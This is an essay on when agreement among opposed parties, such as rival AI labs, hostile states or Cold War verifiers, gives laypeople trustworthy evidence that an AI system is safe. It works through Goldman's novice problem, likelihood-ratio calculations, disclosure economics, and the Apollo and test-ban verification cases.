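# Agreement among opposed parties as evidence of AI safety that laypeople can trust

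## What problem is agreement between opponents meant to solve?

Agreement between opponents can give people evidence about claims they cannot check themselves. If several parties examine a claim that each would benefit from finding false, and all of them accept it, an outsider who understands none of the technical detail has some reason to accept it too. This matters for artificial intelligence because most people live alongside AI systems whose safety they cannot assess, and the companies and governments that vouch for those systems usually benefit from them.

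The Apollo Moon landings are a good example. In July 1969 the United States announced that two of its astronauts had walked on the Moon, and almost nobody could check this except the Soviet Union, which badly wanted a success of its own. According to the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, the unmanned Soviet craft Luna 15 was trying during the Apollo 11 mission to land, collect lunar soil and bring it back before the Americans returned.

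Soviet engineers had prepared to monitor the Apollo missions. In *Memories of Several Events of the Moon Exploration Era*, Molotov and Timofeev (2019), who took part in the work, recall that late in 1967 Dmitry Ustinov, a senior Soviet official, ordered a station that could receive Apollo's signals, so that the American programme could be monitored objectively. Existing Soviet equipment worked in a different frequency band, so the engineers built new receivers and attached them to a 32-metre dish at Simferopol in Crimea. From December 1968 to November 1969 they followed Apollo 8, 10, 11 and 12. They received voices and telemetry (the readings a spacecraft transmits about its own systems) well, but television poorly. Arms-control specialists call a state's own instruments for watching another state "national technical means".

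If the Moon landing had been a hoax, the Soviet Union would have had a good chance of detecting it and every reason to tell the world. Instead, President Nikolai Podgorny sent Richard Nixon a telegram of congratulations after splashdown, as Time reported in *The Moon*. In October the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, spoke at a Kremlin rally of the "outstanding flight" of the Apollo astronauts, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Co-operation In Space Urged*. Someone who knows nothing about radio engineering can still see why this response is some evidence that the landing was real.

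Most people are in the position of the 1969 newspaper reader when it comes to AI. They are laypeople, meaning that they cannot assess the technical evidence but can learn who the parties are, what they want and what they said. The evidence that an AI system is safe includes tests for dangerous abilities, records of deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, studies of its internal workings, and arguments that these results will carry over from testing to real use. Understanding any of these takes training. The philosopher Neil Levy remarks in passing in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that he has little hope of understanding how a large language model functions, though he can easily see whether ChatGPT is working or has broken down. Seeing that a system works does not show that it is safe, because it can give good answers for a year and still have a flaw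 that shows only when somebody sets out to misuse it.

A developer knows the most about its own AI system, but its statement that the system is safe is weak evidence. It would say so if the system were safe, and would quite likely say so if it were not. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is close to one. This can happen without anyone lying. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) cites a survey of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Perhaps the companies mostly sponsored work on drugs they already expected to do well, but an outsider cannot tell how much of the gap that explains.

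The problem gets worse when the system is a source of power. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens or win its wars has much more at stake than a company that sells a chatbot, and it can also decide who gets to inspect the system. Its assurances therefore deserve less trust, and evidence against them is harder to get.

### Goldman's novice

Goldman's paper is the usual starting point for this sort of question. Two putative experts contradict each other, and a novice, who has no opinions on the subject that he could rely on, must decide which to believe. Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem. Scientists do not face it in the same form, because they can judge a colleague partly by their own knowledge of the field. The novice is more like a juror with two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and has good eyesight.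 Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might do similar work for the novice:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts on one side or the other;
- appraisals of the experts by "meta-experts", including the appraisals that stand behind degrees and other credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

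People's everyday habits of judging messages resemble this list, with systematic departures, as Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) argue in *Non experts*.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best source. Only a specialist can now say whether Santa Fe will see an eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there can check on the day, and an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns some trust. Track records work badly for AI safety, because ordinary people can see that the claim "this system will not cause a disaster" is false if a disaster happens, but can never quite confirm that it is true. Arguments are not much more help, since a novice can notice who leaves an objection unanswered but, as Goldman admits, may mistake a skilled debater's polish for mastery of the subject. Credentials show that someone is generally competent, but they are little evidence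 that the person is being honest about a particular system.

That leaves agreement and interests, and the argument from opponents combines them. Goldman treats them separately, and on agreement he is careful. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds nothing to his word. For the agreement of a second expert Y to add to that of a first expert X on a hypothesis H, this must hold:

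P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) > P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false)

Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, but Y need not be wholly independent of X. On Goldman's account, Y can meet this condition by listening to X's reasons, thinking of objections that X never considered, and agreeing only after finding that those objections fail.

An opponent who gains when X turns out to be wrong has a motive to look for objections that X's friends would not bother with. Goldman argues that if only one of two experts has a reason to lie, a layperson should trust the other. The argument from opponents also gives an expert more credit for accepting a conclusion that his interests would have him reject. An endorsement against interest is a party's public acceptance of a conclusion that harms its interests.

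### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for an AI system's safety uses the idea of an adversarial verifier, a party that examines a claim and would gain if somebody showed it to be false.

1. The parties have opposed interests on this question, so that each claim of safety faces at least one adversarial verifier.
2. Each party could have found a serious flaw, had there been one.
3. Each party would have published a flaw that it found.
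4. The parties did not fail for a common reason.
5. All of them endorse the conclusion.

If the system had a serious flaw, one of the verifiers would probably have found it and spoken up. Instead they all signed, so the system probably has no serious flaw. How likely this conclusion is depends on three quantities. The detection probability is the chance that a verifier finds a flaw that exists and is not hidden from all of them. The reporting probability is the chance that a verifier who has found a flaw says so in public. The joint failure probability is the chance that, if the system is unsafe, every verifier stays silent for a common reason.

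To accept the premise about interests, the layperson has to know who would benefit from bad news. This is mostly public knowledge, but the parties' interests must be opposed on the specific question, and general rivalry is not enough. Two AI companies may compete for every customer and still both want the public to think that AI is safe and lawmakers to stay away. The 1969 moon landing is a clear example of opposed interests because the Soviet Union would have gained directly from exposing a fake landing.

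The detection premise is harder for a layperson to judge, because he needs to know whether each party had the access, the skill and the time. He can learn what kind of access a party had, but he cannot easily learn whether its tests were any good. A developer that tests a rival's models (a cross-evaluation) typically sees less than an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. The Apollo case was again easier to judge. A newspaper reader in 1969 is unlikely to have heard of the Simferopol station, which Molotov and Timofeev say a Russian magazine described in 2005. But he knew that the Soviet Union flew its own craft to the Moon, and could guess that it was able to listen to another country's.

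The layperson has to know whether each party was free and willing to publish its findings. A captured verifier, one that depends on the party it checks for money, access, staff or careers, may keep quiet. Supposed opponents may collude, by explicit or tacit agreement, to keep a flaw from the public. A verifier may also have its own reasons for silence, such as a secret method that publication would reveal.

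The premise about common failure covers collusion too, but its distinctive worry is shared blind spots, flaws that none of the verifiers can see because they share methods, sources or assumptions. Goldman has a similar worry about bias that affects a whole discipline and that novices will struggle to detect. Even the Simferopol engineers were not fully independent of the Americans, since they used the launch and landing times in American broadcasts to work out where to point their antenna. This was probably harmless, because knowing where to aim would not have let them pick up a signal from near the Moon unless there was a transmitter there. But it takes a little engineering knowledge to see that, and a layperson would not be able to make the equivalent judgment about AI.

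People get the last premise wrong in two ways, even though checking it seems to require only reading what the parties said.

### Silence, and agreement on what

An opponent's silence is weak evidence of agreement because it can have several causes. On the night of the Moon landing, Moscow television and radio kept to their usual programmes, according to The Baron's *Moon landing* (2019), a comment on a site for former Reuters staff. *Men walk on the Moon!*, from the Open Society Archives, shows that Pravda, the party newspaper, gave the event a short paragraph among six other small foreign items at the bottom of its front page. From this coverage alone, an outsider could not have told whether the Soviet leaders believed the Americans, doubted them without proof, or simply hated the story. Resentment would have been natural, since *Why so few North Koreans know about the 1969 moon landing*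 (NK News, 2017) describes the landing as a major embarrassment for Moscow. Podgorny's telegram ruled out most of these explanations. Similarly, a critic who has published nothing against an AI system may have examined it and found it sound, or may never have had access to it.

An opponent may refuse to endorse a conclusion it has no evidence against, because endorsing it would help a rival or look weak at home. Laypeople can therefore learn little about a system from a missing endorsement, and it would be a mistake to treat one as a warning. Because any party can block agreement by declining to sign, laypeople will often lack this evidence for systems that are in fact safe.

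The value of agreement also depends on what exactly the parties agreed on. The finding "Our tests did not get this model to give useful instructions for a nerve agent" concerns one version of the model, one set of tests and one danger. "This system is safe" is a much larger claim, because it covers situations that nobody has tried and includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Opponents can therefore agree on every finding and still disagree about safety, so a layperson who reads that rivals have "confirmed the results" needs to know which results. The Apollo example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the landing was a single past event and Soviet engineers recorded signals while it happened, whereas nobody can record an AI system's future behaviour.

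### Can novices do this at all?

Levy thinks philosophers have asked too much of the novice. He agrees that Goldman's sources are marks of a reliable expert and that people use them, but he argues that when it is really unclear whom to trust, applying them well takes the expertise the novice lacks. Scientists constantly and properly depend on each other, and how much deference is healthy differs between subfields, so a person has to know the field to judge whether its experts are independent enough for their consensus to be trusted. Judging experts' interests is no easier, in his view. Climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and the scientists' defenders accuse the sceptics of taking industry money. The tobacco industry funded plenty of real research, so it took expertise to see how its money corrupted the science. Levy compares a novice who rules on such matters to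 an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement in a field that is not his own. He thinks the criteria only extend trust that a person already has, for example in universities or newspapers, to new people and claims, so somebody who starts by trusting the wrong sources will extend that misplaced trust.

A defender of the argument from opponents has a decent reply. Levy's argument is about choosing between experts who still disagree, whereas here the opponents agree, and Levy himself accepts that consensus is, other things being equal, a strong reason to believe. The novice also has a simpler question to answer, because everyone knew that the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, while it takes a glaciologist to judge whether two glaciologists defer to each other too much. And if trust can only spread from sources that people already trust, then endorsement from several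 hostile camps is unusually useful, because people with different loyalties can each find a party they already trust among the signatories.

The reply leaves two problems. The tobacco case shows that a developer could pay friendly critics and present them as opponents, although this is harder to do with a hostile state than with a think tank. More seriously, a novice can learn about the parties' motives from their public enmity, but not about their competence. Thomas Grundmann discusses a similar problem in *Experts*. He holds that agreement among reliable and independent experts is an excellent sign of truth, but points out that laypeople must already know who the experts are before they can use it. He proposes that they trust science as an institution that selects competent people until they learn that it has stopped working properly. Laypeople could perhaps extend the same provisional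 trust to those who test AI systems, though AI safety testing is much younger than, say, chemistry, and has had less time to earn it. A layperson can learn from newspapers that two governments are enemies, but he has to ask somebody else whether the tests that both governments ran could have exposed the flaw, and he still has to decide whom to ask.

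## How much is agreement between opponents worth as evidence?

A developer's assurance that its system is safe is weak evidence because the developer would quite likely say the same about an unsafe system. To judge how much stronger an opponent's endorsement is, a layperson needs some idea of how often that opponent would endorse a system with a serious flaw.

### One verifier

Suppose the system has a serious flaw. A verifier will endorse the system only if the verifier misses the flaw, or finds it and hides it. If the verifier finds the flaw with probability d, and reports it once found with probability r, then it exposes the flaw with probability d·r and fails to expose it with probability 1 − d·r.

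The calculation needs one assumption, which is that a verifier with nothing to report is as likely to endorse whether or not the system is safe. Call that likelihood e, and count a verifier that has decided to hide a flaw as having nothing to report. A safe system then gets the endorsement with probability e, and an unsafe one with probability e·(1 − d·r). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

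LR = e / [e·(1 − d·r)] = 1/(1 − d·r)

Because e cancels, the verifier's readiness to endorse doesn't matter, as long as it is the same in both cases.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system is safe after the endorsement are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a layperson starts at even odds, or 50%. If the developer endorses its own system and its d·r is 0.1, the ratio is 1.1 and he moves to 53%. If a rival with a d·r of 0.9 endorses the system, the ratio is 10 and he moves to 91%.

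The developer in this example could be at least as skilled as the rival. It built the system and might find nine flaws in ten, but if it publishes only one in nine of those it finds, its d·r is still 0.1. The endorsement of an honest amateur who finds one flaw in ten and publishes every one of them is worth exactly as much. A party's interests affect r, while its skill and access affect d. Because the formula multiplies the two, a high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other. A bitter enemy of the developer might publish anything it found, but if it can only type questions into the public version of the system, its d might be 0.3. Its endorsement then has a ratio of 1.4 and moves the layperson from 50% to 59%.

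The ratio also climbs steeply as d·r approaches 1. A d·r of 0.5 gives a ratio of 2, 0.8 gives 5, 0.9 gives 10, 0.95 gives 20 and 0.99 gives 100. No layperson can tell a verifier that exposes 90% of serious flaws from one that exposes 95%, yet the second verifier's endorsement is worth twice as much. So laypeople can reasonably hope to sort verifiers into rough classes (nearly worthless, useful, strong), but any precise figure is a guess.

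The assumption about e is probably too harsh on some verifiers. A laboratory that does not want to publish a flaw it has found may still prefer saying nothing to signing a false statement that could later hurt it. The formula gives a ratio of only 1.8 for a verifier that finds nine flaws in ten and reports half of what it finds. But if that verifier never signs when it knows of a flaw, it endorses an unsafe system only when it has missed the flaw, and the ratio rises to 10.

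Silence from this same verifier gives a layperson no reason to change his mind, though its signature would be strong evidence. Suppose it signs only half the time when it has found nothing wrong, so that it stays silent about half of all safe systems. It also stays silent about half of all unsafe ones, because in 45% of cases it finds the flaw and hides it, and in another 5% it misses the flaw and does not bother to sign.

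Hostile parties may also invent flaws. If a government does this as often for safe systems as for unsafe ones where it has no real flaw to report, the ratio for its endorsement stays the same, for the same reason that e cancelled. But its accusations become much less informative, and it will endorse systems so rarely that laypeople seldom benefit.

### Several verifiers

If two rivals fail independently, the chance that both fail to expose a flaw is the product of their separate chances. With a d·r of 0.9 each, that is 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which moves a layperson who started at 50% to 99%. Matching a single rival with a d·r of 0.9 would take 22 independent endorsements with a d·r of 0.1 each.

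Independence is the assumption that most needs checking. Write q for the joint failure probability, which covers shared blind spots and collusion. In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − q, the verifiers succeed or fail separately, as before. The ratio for several endorsements together is then:

LR = 1/[q + (1 − q)·∏(1 − d·r)]

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the verifiers are multiplied. With q = 0.1 and the same two rivals, the bottom of the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and the ratio falls from 100 to 9.2. That is slightly less than the ratio for a single rival with no chance of failing for a common reason.

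As more rivals endorse, the product shrinks towards zero but q stays the same, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/q. The ratios below assume that every rival has a d·r of 0.9. The probability that the system is safe, starting from even odds, is in brackets.

| Rivals endorsing | q = 0 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (91%) | 9.2 (90%) | 5.3 (84%) |
| 2 | 100 (99%) | 50 (98%) | 9.2 (90%) |
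| 3 | 1,000 (99.9%) | 91 (98.9%) | 9.9 (90.8%) |
| Any number | no limit | at most 100 (99%) | at most 10 (90.9%) |

With q at 0.1, the third rival adds almost nothing and the hundredth adds even less. Halving q to 0.05 would raise the value of two rivals' agreement from 9.2 to about 17, a larger gain than any number of extra signatures could provide. The layperson should therefore care more about how likely the signatories are to have failed together than about how many there are.

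The layperson's own ignorance has a similar effect. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that a rival's tests are good (d·r = 0.9) and that they are poor (d·r = 0.1). The chance that the rival fails to expose a flaw is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The average is 0.5, so the endorsement is worth only 2. Averaging the two ratios, 10 and 1.1, would wrongly put its worth between 5 and 6. If a second rival uses the same tests, their joint endorsement is worth only 2.4, because the two rivals' tests are either both good or both poor. The endorsements of ten such rivals are together worth less than 6. This is a serious limit, because the quality of a whole field's testing methods is what a layperson is least able to judge.

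These inputs are illustrative, the percentages are not estimates for real laboratories, and the even starting odds were chosen for convenience. With a likelihood ratio of 9.2, someone who already thought the system 90% likely to be safe would move to 98.8%, and someone who started at 20% would move to 70%. Whether a remaining 1.2% chance of a serious flaw is acceptable depends on what the flaw could do, which the formula doesn't measure. Whatever the inputs, an opponent's interest in finding flaws can't make up for a lack of skill at finding them, and a shared cause of failure limits how much any amount of agreement is worth.

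### Do followers add anything?

The formula with q treats dependence as a matter of degree. Philosophers have argued over the extreme case, in which one expert takes the whole opinion from another. Goldman derives his verdict on the guru's followers by writing the likelihood ratio for two experts in a form equivalent to this one, where X(H) means that X believes the hypothesis H:

[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H)]

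The left-hand fraction is what a novice learns from X alone, and the right-hand fraction is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to agree whether H is true or false, so both probabilities in the right-hand fraction are 1 and the fraction is 1. The fraction is still 1 if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, but is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

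The same calculation shows how much partial dependence weakens the evidence. For the two rivals with q = 0.1, the first endorsement is worth 5.3, and the second multiplies that by only 1.7, whereas an independent rival's would have multiplied it by 10. The second rival passes Goldman's test, since it is more likely to agree when the system is safe, but its agreement adds much less than its skill and motives would suggest.

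Goldman therefore rejects judging a claim by how many experts are on each side. A small group of reliable experts who formed their views separately can outweigh a larger group who did not, and he would not tell a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a novice could presume experts are independent unless there is evidence against it. Goldman replies that even experts who have never influenced each other have very often learned from the same third person, and that novices can know this. This seems true of AI too. People who test these systems read each other's papers and move between employers, so a layperson who presumes they are independent will usually overestimate how independent they are.

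Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but offers a qualified defence of it. He rejects the non-independence principle, which in Goldman's version holds that a novice who knows two or more people's opinions to be totally non-independent should not be swayed, even a little, by more than one of them. Coady argues that this principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing.

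A pure follower, which takes its opinion wholly from someone else, might still add evidence. Suppose two testing firms disagree about an AI system, and the more careful firm is right. A third company does no tests. It copies the verdict of the firm it considers more careful, and it picks correctly seven times in ten. The company will then endorse the system with probability 0.7 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe, so its endorsement is about 2.3 times as likely for a safe system. The endorsement is evidence because the company used some judgement in deciding whom to copy.

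This example is consistent with Goldman's inequality, because the company is more likely to agree with the verdict "safe" when it is true. But it contradicts the stronger claim that total dependence makes an opinion worthless. In practice the example is little help to a layperson, who would have to know that the follower chooses well. When a small laboratory endorses a system because of a larger one's tests, he should give the endorsement some credit only if he has a reason to trust the small laboratory's choice of whom to believe. Otherwise it is safer to follow Goldman's advice and ignore the endorsement.

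Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, which he thinks brings out an important truth behind Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. Once a few have decided the same way, a sensible person will go along even if his own evidence points mildly in the other direction, and from then on each new decision adds no new information. If two large laboratories had endorsed a system, a smaller third laboratory whose tests gave a slightly worrying result might reasonably conclude that its own tests were at fault, and the public would never learn of the result.

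A computer simulation in Huang's *Track Records* gives some support to this worry about opinions that feed on each other. Simulated scientists try to estimate the bias of a coin. Each tosses it once per round and updates its opinion with some error, and everyone can see everyone else's record of predictions. In the baseline version, the scientists use only their own tosses. In the other version, they also average in the current opinions of the scientists with the best records, without seeing those scientists' tosses. The scientists who listened to each other ended up less accurate on the whole, and the ones whose opinions were most sought were less reliably the accurate ones. Huang attributes this to the community settling too early on the views of a few people. Estimating the bias of a coin is much simpler than testing an AI system, so the result shows that this can happen, not how often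 it does. It suggests that verifiers should finish their own tests before they read each other's verdicts, and that sharing evidence may be safer than sharing conclusions.

### When opponents have reason to reveal the truth

So far the layperson has supplied the value of r. Economists have tried to work out when opposition between the parties raises it, and their answers depend on whether the parties can prove what they say.

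Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study parties who want to influence a decision and hold verifiable information. These parties can withhold evidence but not forge it, like a seller who may or may not show a buyer the audited accounts. The paper finds that competition between them brings out everything relevant only with some decision-makers, contrary to the conventional wisdom that it does so in general.

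If the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issue and about what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary, because she can treat every missing document as bad news. Suppose a developer has run a safety test with scores from 0 to 10 and publishes nothing. She assumes the score was 0, so a developer that scored anything higher does better to publish. But a layperson who has never heard of the test cannot notice that the result is missing.

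Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally sufficient when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, as most members of the public are about AI safety. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for knowledge and sophistication. The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* says that, in lawsuits, this result requires that both sides be equally informed, that both have access to verifiable evidence of the truth, and that one of them prefer the decision that even a naive judge would reach if she knew everything.

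The reasoning is roughly as follows. Suppose a naive public is about to trust a system that it would reject if it saw all the evidence. A party that wants the system rejected can get its way by publishing what it knows. The same is true of every mistaken decision, so no mistake can last while some well-informed party would gain by correcting it. The public doesn't need to understand strategy, because the party with the motive will publish the evidence. If the assumptions hold, this is close to a proof that r is near one.

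Several of these assumptions do not hold for AI. The parties are not equally informed, since the developer usually knows far more than its rivals, and even the developer may not know of a flaw. Only some of the evidence is verifiable. If a rival finds a sequence of questions that makes a system explain how to build a weapon, other experts can repeat it and see. But nobody can prove that no such sequence exists, so evidence of a flaw is much easier to verify than evidence of safety. The public can therefore take an endorsement only as a report that the verifier looked for flaws and found none. How much that is worth depends on d, which Milgrom and Roberts in effect set at one.

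A laboratory that exposes a rival's flaw may also face a lawsuit, give away its testing methods or provoke the rival into scrutinizing the laboratory's own models. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows why these risks matter when there are several informants. Roughly, its theorem is that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other's opinion, on average, closer to his own initial belief.

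Suppose a developer thinks its system is 90% likely to be safe, while a critic puts the chance at 20%. They consider a test that safe systems pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones pass 30% of the time. The developer expects a pass, so on average it expects the critic to move up from 20% to about 37%. The critic expects a failure, so on average the critic expects the developer to come down from 90% to about 73%. These expectations cannot both be right, but they give both sides a reason to agree to the test beforehand. People who sincerely disagree may therefore find it easier to agree on how to settle the question than on the answer.

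The theorem also implies that adding a verifier can weaken the evidence. If a critic expects somebody else to reveal evidence, he expects the public to come round to his view anyway, so he has less reason to publish his own. Kartik and colleagues find that, under some conditions, when disclosure is costly, more disclosure by one party leads to less by another, and an additional informant can leave the audience worse off. In the terms used here, a second rival can lower the first one's r. One rival with a d·r of 0.9 gives a ratio of 10, but two rivals whose d·r has dropped to 0.6 because each counts on the other give only 6.25. When concealing or falsifying information is costly instead, the effect reverses, and disclosure by one party encourages disclosure by others. This is a decent argument for legally protecting laboratories that publish flaws and penalizing those that hide them, because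 such rules determine whether one more verifier helps.

Milgrom and Roberts start with parties who already have the evidence, but somebody has to find the flaws in an AI system. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) considers how to motivate people to search when their pay can depend only on the final decision. Suppose a regulator asks one investigator to look for reasons both for and against releasing a system. If he finds strong reasons on both sides, they cancel out and the decision is the same as if he had found nothing, so the regulator cannot reward him for his work. He may also be tempted to hide half of what he found. If the regulator instead gives one investigator the case for release and another the case against, each has a reason to work hard. A later article in the Bulletin of Economic Research, *Partisan Advocates*, adds that agents who already favour one side cost less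 to hire than impartial ones, and that a decision-maker prefers partisan advocacy to other arrangements.

The formula therefore simplifies by having interests act through r and skill through d, since an opponent who badly wants to find a flaw will spend more time looking, which raises d as well. In Dewatripont and Tirole's setting, somebody designs the rewards so that the search is worth the effort, but nobody does this for AI laboratories. A laboratory that spends months testing a rival's system bears the whole cost, while any customers who leave the rival may go to a third company. An environmental group that wants to stop a dam gets everything it wants if the dam is not built, so its motive to search is probably stronger. Commercial rivalry may thus give laboratories a reason to publish a flaw they come across, but much less reason to look for one.

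*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyses the remaining case, in which the parties cannot prove anything and each simply tells the public what it thinks. A decision-maker hears from two experts, one after the other. Both know the truth, and both want to pull her decision away from what would be best for her. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, everyone does as well as they can given what the others do and draws correct inferences from what they see. No such equilibrium gives her the whole truth. Consulting both experts is always beneficial if they are biased in opposite directions, but it is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction.

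Under that result, an extra endorsement from a party with the same bias adds nothing, whereas under the formula it adds a little. Rival AI companies all benefit when the public is relaxed about AI, so they may be closer to experts with the same bias than to opponents. If so, a second company's endorsement of the first is worth about as much to a layperson as the first company's own word.

Which of these two cases is closer to the layperson's position depends on whether anyone can check the evidence for him. He can't check it himself, so a reproducible demonstration of a flaw may look no different to him from a bare accusation. If independent experts repeat the demonstration and newspapers report that it worked, he gets most of the benefit of verifiable information. But if every expert he might turn to is on one side or the other, he has only two biased advisers who can prove nothing.

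Krishna and Morgan find that even such advisers may reveal the whole truth if the debate continues and each can rebut the other. A developer that overstated its system's safety, or a critic who exaggerated its dangers, would have to expect a rebuttal from the other. But the experts in their model know the truth from the start, and rebuttal works by removing the incentive to hide or distort it. It raises r but not d, so if both parties have missed a flaw, rebutting each other won't expose it, however long they debate.

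## What did Cold War arms control show about verification between enemies?

The United States and the Soviet Union each assumed that the other would cheat if it could get away with it. They still negotiated over limits on nuclear weapons from the late 1950s, and each needed a way to check the other's promises. Their evidence came from what each could observe from a distance, what the other side declared, and what inspectors saw on site.

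Using national technical means, each side could monitor the other without its permission, counting missile silos by satellite and detecting underground explosions with seismometers thousands of kilometres away. If Washington accepted on this evidence that Moscow was keeping to a limit, that meant it had looked and seen no breach. This was strong evidence of compliance for things that are hard to hide, such as a huge radar, but very weak evidence for a warhead stored in a shed.

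In a data exchange, each side tells the other how many weapons it has and where, or hands over technical records. When one side accepted the other's figures, this showed only that the figures didn't conflict with its own intelligence. But declarations made checking easier, because a state that lied about a particular base could be caught if anyone looked there.

On-site inspectors could determine whether a given missile had been cut up, or how many warheads it carried, but they could not vouch for places they never visited. The International Atomic Energy Agency has the same problem when it inspects civilian nuclear sites.

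### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to discuss how to detect breaches of a ban on nuclear tests. In effect there were only two parties. Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence staff that the CIA later declassified, that the Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegates presented papers the Soviets had apparently prepared and contributed nothing of substance. Their signatures, like the agreement of the guru's followers in Goldman's example, added nothing to the Soviet one.

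The two real parties had opposed positions. The Soviet Union had announced it was suspending its own tests and wanted the West to stop too, so its scientists tended to make detection look easy, while the Western scientists stressed the difficulties. Their arguments were often productive. When the Soviets gave theoretical ranges at which listening posts could detect an explosion's sound waves, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western conclusions with minor changes.

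Underground tests were the hardest problem because their seismic waves resemble those of earthquakes. To monitor the whole world for explosions as small as one kiloton, the West at first wanted about 650 stations and the Soviets proposed 100. The two sides settled for a less sensitive system, which would identify at least 90% of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb. The West calculated that this would take 160 to 170 stations on land, and the Soviets calculated 130. Shortly before the conference ended, the Soviets accepted the Western number. The final plan added about ten ships.

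The plan required the Soviet Union to accept 15 to 20 stations on its territory, each with 30 or more staff, and to let inspectors visit the sites of events that the network could not identify. Scoville expected 20 to 100 such events a year worldwide. He also noticed that the Soviets had pressed for a system that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, whereas a state that planned to cheat would have welcomed a weaker one. He concluded that the Soviets did not then intend to test in secret, and that they would openly abandon an agreement before they risked being caught. In 1961 the Soviet Union did end an informal pause in testing by announcing that it would resume.

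The agreed threshold of five kilotons lasted only a few months. To tell explosions from earthquakes, the experts relied mainly on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so strong signals from several stations are usually enough to tell them apart. The experts estimated signal strength from a single underground explosion, the American Rainier test of September 1957. In further American underground tests in October 1958, the signals were only about 60% of the expected size, and the first motion was also weaker than expected beyond 2,000 kilometres.

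The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records how American officials interpreted this on 30 December. Government seismologists had concluded that the experts' claims about five-kiloton explosions were true of explosions of about twenty kilotons. The network could still detect explosions about as well as before, but it would be much worse at identifying them. The seismologists admitted that their own data were also inadequate, and one scientist at the meeting said that further tests could move the estimate in either direction.

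This is a clear case of a shared blind spot. Nobody had colluded, and the Soviet scientists had argued hard over several other points, but they had no comparable data of their own on the strength of the seismic signal. Scoville says the Rainier results convinced them. Their endorsement of the five-kiloton figure therefore added little to the American evidence for it, even though it came from an enemy after seven weeks of argument.

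The correction also made it harder for laypeople to know which figure to trust. One official at the December meeting pointed out that the American public regarded the Geneva report as authoritative. The new figure came only from the Americans, and it supported their long-standing claim that detection was difficult. Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, wanted to show the data to the Soviets before publishing them, because he feared that publishing first would cast doubt on American motives. A sensible newspaper reader would probably have trusted the jointly agreed figure more, although the American revision used better evidence.

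### Did the Soviet Union break the 150-kiloton limit?

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, but the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited them to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Both governments said from 1976 that they were observing the limit, but for much of the time between then and 1990 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking it.

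Any seismometer network could detect a 150-kiloton explosion. The difficulty was in measuring its size, or yield. Seismologists work out the yield q, in kilotons, from the magnitude M of the seismic waves:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

They fit the constants A and B to explosions of known size. The Americans used their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the colder, older rock beneath the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, lets the waves through. The same bomb therefore produces larger waves at Semipalatinsk, and the Nevada formula overestimates the yield there unless it is corrected. In 1965, the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

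*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the fullest account of what followed, but it is not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that favoured a complete test ban and took part in the dispute. According to the paper, in 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the charge of "likely" violations that the US government repeated from 1981 to 1990.

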